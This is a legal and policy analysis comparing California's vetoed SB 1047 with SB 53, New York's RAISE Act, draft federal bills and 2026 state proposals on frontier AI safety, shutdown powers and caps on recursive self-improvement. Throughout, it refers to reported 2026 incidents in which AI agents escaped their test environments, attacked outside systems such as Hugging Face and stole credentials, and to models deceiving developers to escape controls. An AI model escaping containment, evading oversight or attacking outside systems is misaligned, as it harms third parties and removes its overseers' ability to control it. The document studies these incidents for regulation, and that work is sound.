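SB 1047 never took effect and no court has ruled on the allegations, so the following comparison is analysis. It assumes that the state's account of the facts is accurate and that the experimental models were large enough to be covered models.

SB 1047 would have made the biggest difference to what the Attorney General knew. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident could start once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened, even if it was not certain. This matters because OpenAI has maintained that it did not know. If its staff had seen signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, the 72 hours might have started then, and the state might have received a warning before the agents reached Hugging Face.

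The duty might not have covered all 80 losses of control. An incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have left out an agent that briefly reached a harmless website. OpenAI would have had more difficulty leaving out agents that were attacking outside systems.

The bill would also have made some violations easier to prove. The state can now use OpenAI's internal policies against it only by arguing that the company misled people about them or acted unfairly. Under SB 1047, failing to implement the safety protocol would have been a violation by itself. The Attorney General could have demanded the full protocol and audit report without a dispute over a subpoena, but the bill gave no similar right to obtain the company's logs or internal messages.

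The attack would probably have met the condition for a fine, because stolen credentials and copied datasets are at least arguably "theft or misappropriation of property." The amount would have depended on the cost of training the experimental models. If training them had cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million.

The state would have had a weaker case under the duties that required reasonable care than under the duties to follow the protocol and report incidents. The reasonable care duties concerned critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and access to five datasets falls far short of that. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was a serious security failure but not evidence of an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state would have answered that the same agents could have attacked a power company.

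SB 1047 would have added less to the state's power to get court orders. The suit shows that the Attorney General can already use nuisance law to ask a judge to stop dangerous testing, without waiting for a catastrophe. Before July, the state lacked information about the danger and a specific rule that OpenAI had broken.

The older laws might also have weakened the bill's limit on fines. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other statutes, and SB 1047 did not limit how other laws applied. The Attorney General could have argued that training without a protocol was an unlawful business practice and asked for $2,500 for each violation, even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have objected that the legislature had deliberately ruled out fines for harmless violations. Even if the state had won, the fines would have been trivial unless the court found thousands of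 violations.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that again addressed when a government may step in. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This condition closely resembles one of the exceptions in Anthropic's letter of July 2024.

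Every version of SB 1047 that had an imminence test made it easier to meet than one requiring a catastrophic threat. Even the July text required only a threat to public safety before a court could order a shutdown. The enrolled bill did not require such a threat for an injunction. It also let a court leave a model in use and order something much milder, such as a safety protocol or better monitoring.

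The draft's test would have been difficult to meet in all three earlier cases. A missing protocol is not an imminent catastrophe. Stolen weights might lead to one, but blocking the developer's own copies would not stop the thief. After the Hugging Face attack, the government would have had to persuade a judge that another escape was imminent and likely to be catastrophic, when the known damage from this one was access to five datasets. By the time the evidence was strong enough, there would probably be little time left for a court case.

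A high bar is defensible because an order to block a model can destroy a large investment and cut off its users, and a government could abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. A court hearing and a demanding standard of proof protect against these risks. But the concerns are weaker for an order to watch a test or repair a faulty sandbox.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal to regulate frontier AI much like aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer must convince the regulator that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. Under the draft, a developer could release its model unless the government proved in court that a catastrophe was imminent.

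## Duties to disclose and state-set standards after the veto

A legislature that wants AI developers to prevent disasters can impose a duty of care, a duty to disclose or a standard set by the state. A duty of care requires a developer to act as a careful developer would, and a court decides what a careful developer would have done. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Under a state-set standard, public officials write the rule, and the developer must meet it regardless of its own plan.

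The earlier virology test shows how far the results can differ. Suppose specialists think a model becomes dangerous at 180 correct answers out of 400. In the last column, the state requires extra filters for any model that scores above 150.

| What the company does | Duty of care | Duty to disclose | State-set limit of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a limit of 240, then releases a model that scores 200 without extra filters | Breach, if a careful developer would have known that 240 was too high | No breach | Breach |
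| Publishes a limit of 100, then releases a model that scores 120 without extra filters | Probably no breach | Breach | No breach |
| Publishes no plan, then releases a model that scores 120 without extra filters | Probably no breach | Breach | No breach |

Under a duty to disclose, a company can be held to its published safety commitments, even when breaking them does no harm, but it can still choose a dangerous limit. SB 1047 combined disclosure with a duty of care, so a court could have examined the limit a company chose. The bill gave the state little power to set safety standards itself. SB 53, which California enacted after the veto, kept the disclosure requirement but left out the duty of care.

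### The veto message

Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He was right that the bill excluded such models. It would have imposed no duties on the developer of a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, and the state agency could not have lowered the cost threshold to include it. But this gap is a reason to pass another law for specialized models, and it hardly justifies leaving the large ones without any. The objection also became less persuasive a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

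Newsom also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The duties did depend on the model rather than its use, so a company whose covered model only summarized emails would have needed a protocol, a yearly audit and a way to shut the model down. However, the bill concerned only critical harms, and the level of security and care it required varied with the risk. The setting is also a poor guide to the dangers of a general-purpose model, because someone who steals the weights of an email assistant can use them for something else. Newsom's test would suit hiring tools and medical software better, since their harms depend mostly on where people use them.

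Newsom also objected in his veto message that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." The bill's threshold was partly a guess. Yet he agreed in the same message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that companies must adopt safety protocols. These positions are compatible only if evidence about a model's abilities can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The bill's tests before release would have produced some evidence of that kind.

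In his veto message, Newsom did not argue against reasonable care, the shutdown duty or the deadline before training, so it is unclear whether he would have signed a bill that imposed the same duties on a different set of models.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the analysis he had found missing from SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the three leaders. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. Senator Wiener then carried SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

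SB 53's main requirement is that large developers "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The framework replaces SB 1047's safety and security protocol.

| Subject | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
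| Safety plan | Must contain measures that meet the duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach to ten subjects |
| Start of training | Plan, security and shutdown capability needed first | No separate deadline |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the company publishes a transparency report |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but the plan must describe how the company uses outside assessors |
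| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30%, but only after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

The revenue test leaves out some companies that SB 1047 would have covered. Suppose a start-up with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue spends $150 million on a training run. SB 1047 would have imposed its full set of duties on the company. SB 53 requires it to publish basic information when it releases the model, to report serious incidents and not to mislead people about catastrophic risks. But the company doesn't need a safety framework, and the act's fines apply only to large developers. A company could stay in this position for years if it trained powerful models without selling anything.

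SB 53 does not list steps a developer must take before training. The act applies to a developer once it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic already has a published framework when it begins its next training run, but the framework need not contain any rule about training. The ten subjects it must cover include thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, and the security of unreleased weights, and the reviews they mention take place when a company decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A company could cover all ten without saying when it would delay or stop a training run.

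The shutdown requirement became even weaker. A 2025 draft would have required companies to describe their ability to shut down a model, but not to have that ability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this was "a disclosure requirement only." The final list does not include shutdown, so companies don't have to discuss it, though they might do so when describing their response to critical incidents.

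SB 53 kept more of SB 1047 in its rules on companies' internal use of their own models. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before internal use, but SB 53 lets the company decide in its framework when to assess the model and what result would stop the work. The state may learn of a worrying result within a few months, but the act gives it no power to stop the use.

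SB 53 imposes no duty of care. A company's framework must describe its safeguards, but the act does not require them to be adequate, so the Attorney General cannot use it against a company merely because a careful competitor would have done more. The nearest substitute is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that ban if it knows its limit of 240 is far too high and tells the public that the limit is safe. It would not break the ban if it honestly believed a bad limit was safe, as long as its statement was reasonable. Victims keep their existing right to sue for negligence.

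The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The silent theft described earlier would therefore not have to be reported under these clauses until someone used the stolen copy to hurt people. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Although the law's main purpose is to inform the state, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the attack injured nobody and began in a test of hacking skills.

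**Penalties.** SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 with the company that trains a harmless model and never publishes a safety plan. It allows a fine of up to $1 million even though nobody has been hurt. The amount is small, however. If a company promises the $20 million filters in its framework and then leaves them out, the fine for one violation is at most

$1 million ÷ $20 million = 5%

of what the company saved. If it had an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be half of that. The state could try to count every release without the filters as a separate violation, but the company would need to release 20 such models before the fines reached the cost of the filters. Bad publicity and the loss of customers may deter companies more than the fine does. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's express power to seek an injunction, so the Attorney General would have to rely on other laws, as in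 the suit against OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill also prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not impose a general duty of care, but this prohibition would have let a court judge the developer's decision to release a model as well as its honesty. Fines would have gone up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These duties applied at release, so the legislature had already dropped the most unusual part of SB 1047, the deadline before training.

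New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely. It applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish and follow a framework, and no longer prohibits unreasonably risky releases. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

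Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment. A developer that sells its models nationwide can probably use much the same document in all three states. That answers some of the industry's complaints about conflicting state laws, but it also means that a weakness in California's framework carries over to the other two.

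### Whether disclosure is enough for now

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. The state is meant to check what the companies tell it. Ziosi and colleagues trace this "trust but verify" approach to the group that Newsom set up after the veto.

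The argument is strongest when nobody knows the right rule. If one developer sets its virology limit at 150 and another at 240, officials can ask both why, and may learn something no committee could have worked out in advance. If a state had made 240 the legal limit in 2024, everyone would have learned to aim for 240. Anthropic made a similar point about "wet clay" when it asked for changes to SB 1047.

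SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, though. It does not require an outside audit, companies write the summaries they send to the state, and nobody has to repeat their tests. The paper accepts that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents, but it treats basic matters as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters a great deal because SB 53 has no equivalent of item (B), which required SB 1047's protocols to be clear enough for an outsider to check. A lenient official might accept a commitment such as "We apply appropriate safeguards before wider release," which would be almost impossible to break.

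The case against relying on disclosure starts with the incentive it gives companies to make vague promises, since they can be fined for breaking precise ones but risk very little with vague ones. A company whose model scores 260, above the limit in its framework, can also raise the limit to 280, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and comply with its own rules again. SB 1047 would also have allowed revisions, but a court could have asked whether a careful developer would have made this one.

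Moses (2026) writes in the post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a personal survey of the field, that no current law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. He also asserts, with less support, that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats. The first claim does not depend on the second, because SB 53 would let a company release a model even after accurately reporting that the risk was high.

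Publishing its plans can still put pressure on a company, mainly when competitors have better plans and customers care. It works badly when all the plans are weak, or when the danger falls on people who never buy the product. Disclosure was therefore a reasonable first step where there was uncertainty about tests, but a poor substitute for a minimum standard on matters that are already clear, such as whether a company monitors a hacking test or can stop its model. The events of 2026 moved much political opinion, including Newsom's, toward this view.

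If the state set the standards, officials would still have to choose between reasonable assurance and reasonable care, but they would do so before training and for every company at once, instead of leaving the question to a judge. If they required tests that catch the dangerous ability 19 times in 20, the developer with a 10 percent chance of training a dangerous model that passes its tests would have to wait for better tests, much as it would under reasonable assurance. If they required only the best tests available, the developer could go ahead, as it probably could under reasonable care.

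### The governor's order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which required two state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws by 16 November. He acted after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their tests. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The agencies had to consider a "kill switch," outside evaluators working at AI companies, and independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires. They also had to propose a wider duty to report incidents, covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents," which would fill the gap in SB 53's definition. The order also required the agencies to speed up work on the auditing laws SB 813 and AB 1405.

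The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, gives the main recommendations. They go beyond SB 1047 in several ways but omit its central standard.

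Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, and independent testers would check models through training, development and release. Unlike SB 1047's yearly auditor, an evaluator working inside the company could see test results during a training run and object while there is still time to act. The recommendations do not require companies to get the state's permission before training, so a company could presumably still start a run without it.

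Much would depend on who selects and pays these evaluators. The report leaves that decision to the legislature, as Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted in comments that appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). An evaluator who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to accept the limit of 240, and SB 1047's auditors would have had the same problem. A state-set minimum would help because the evaluator could cite it instead of defending a personal judgment.

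The report also proposes that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, agreed. Under this definition, the start-up with $5 billion and few customers would need a safety framework.

**Shutdown.** Companies would need containment protocols for shutting down their models, and someone outside the company would have to verify them. This would restore the shutdown capability that SB 1047 required and SB 53 dropped. The report also proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that SB 1047 did not give to any state agency. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another supporter, says the state could also require companies to take corrective action. In the case of the escaped agent, that would work better than a shutdown because the company mainly needed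 to repair its test environment.

An emergency power would let officials act without waiting hours or days for a court. But officials might overreach, a risk Anthropic raised about injunctions in 2024, and that risk is greater if no judge has to agree first. One compromise would be a short time limit followed by a court hearing.

**Automated AI research.** The report proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. SB 1047 had only required companies to consider this danger in their tests. The new proposal seems weaker, at least at first, than a ban, which is how Bullock read it. According to AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom*, the state would have standby authority to cap automated research once such research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The report adds, "We do not recommend that the state impose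 a cap immediately."

The campaign wants a cap now because it expects the technology to move faster than the government. The case for waiting is that automated research also produces safety tools and useful products, and nobody knows what limit would be sensible. But a standby power works only if officials can tell when to use it. A company's researchers would see the signs first, perhaps months before a quarterly summary reached the state. It therefore makes sense for outside verifiers to monitor steps toward self-improvement before anything else, as AVERI asks. Without that monitoring, the case for an immediate cap is stronger.

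The recommendations the Governor listed do not include a duty of care. They would replace the developer's judgment with the state's on some matters and have an outside verifier oversee the rest. This gives companies clearer instructions than "reasonable care" did, but it leaves a gap for dangers that no official has thought of. If a company met every state standard but ignored its own engineers' warning about a new kind of attack, SB 1047 would have let the state sue before anyone was hurt. Under the new proposals, the state could perhaps issue an emergency or corrective order if it found out, but the company would not necessarily have broken the law. Victims could still argue negligence after an injury, since in California meeting a legal minimum does not by itself prove that a company took reasonable care.

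### The legislative position in December 2026

None of these recommendations is law. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session in September, and the campaign wants him to call one before he leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised that from January he would work with the legislature on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and "real shutdown authority." He said companies should not "grade their own safety," which SB 53 in effect allows.

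On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, lawmakers introduced a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have also proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as setting "speed limits." It would restrict the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to recursive self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and outsiders would verify monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

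A cap of this kind is the plainest form of state-set standard, but it limits the share of a developer's chips used for self-improvement, not the number. Under a 20 percent cap, a developer with a million chips may use 200,000 of them this way. If it buys another 500,000, it may use 300,000. Quarterly adjustments could correct for this. Officials would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement. That would be difficult for the same reason SB 1047's exception for training was: an experiment that makes a model's code run faster may help both the next model and today's customers.

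Timing may matter as much as content. Moses points out that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028. An urgency clause would let it take effect immediately but requires two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. With the support SB 1047 had, such a bill would have enough votes in the Senate but fall six short in the Assembly. A reader who replied to Moses's post doubted that safety standards were the right goal, arguing that the next few models will probably be safe and that the real need is to slow training down. The caps address that concern more directly than a test before release does.

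Federal policy is also uncertain. Moses expects the federal government to resist binding state rules, and a Justice Department task force has been challenging California's laws. However, the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest toward licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

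The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines more of the ideas California has considered separately. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet federal standards. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but criticize its timetable, under which the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately but most of the other duties would not begin for 18 months.
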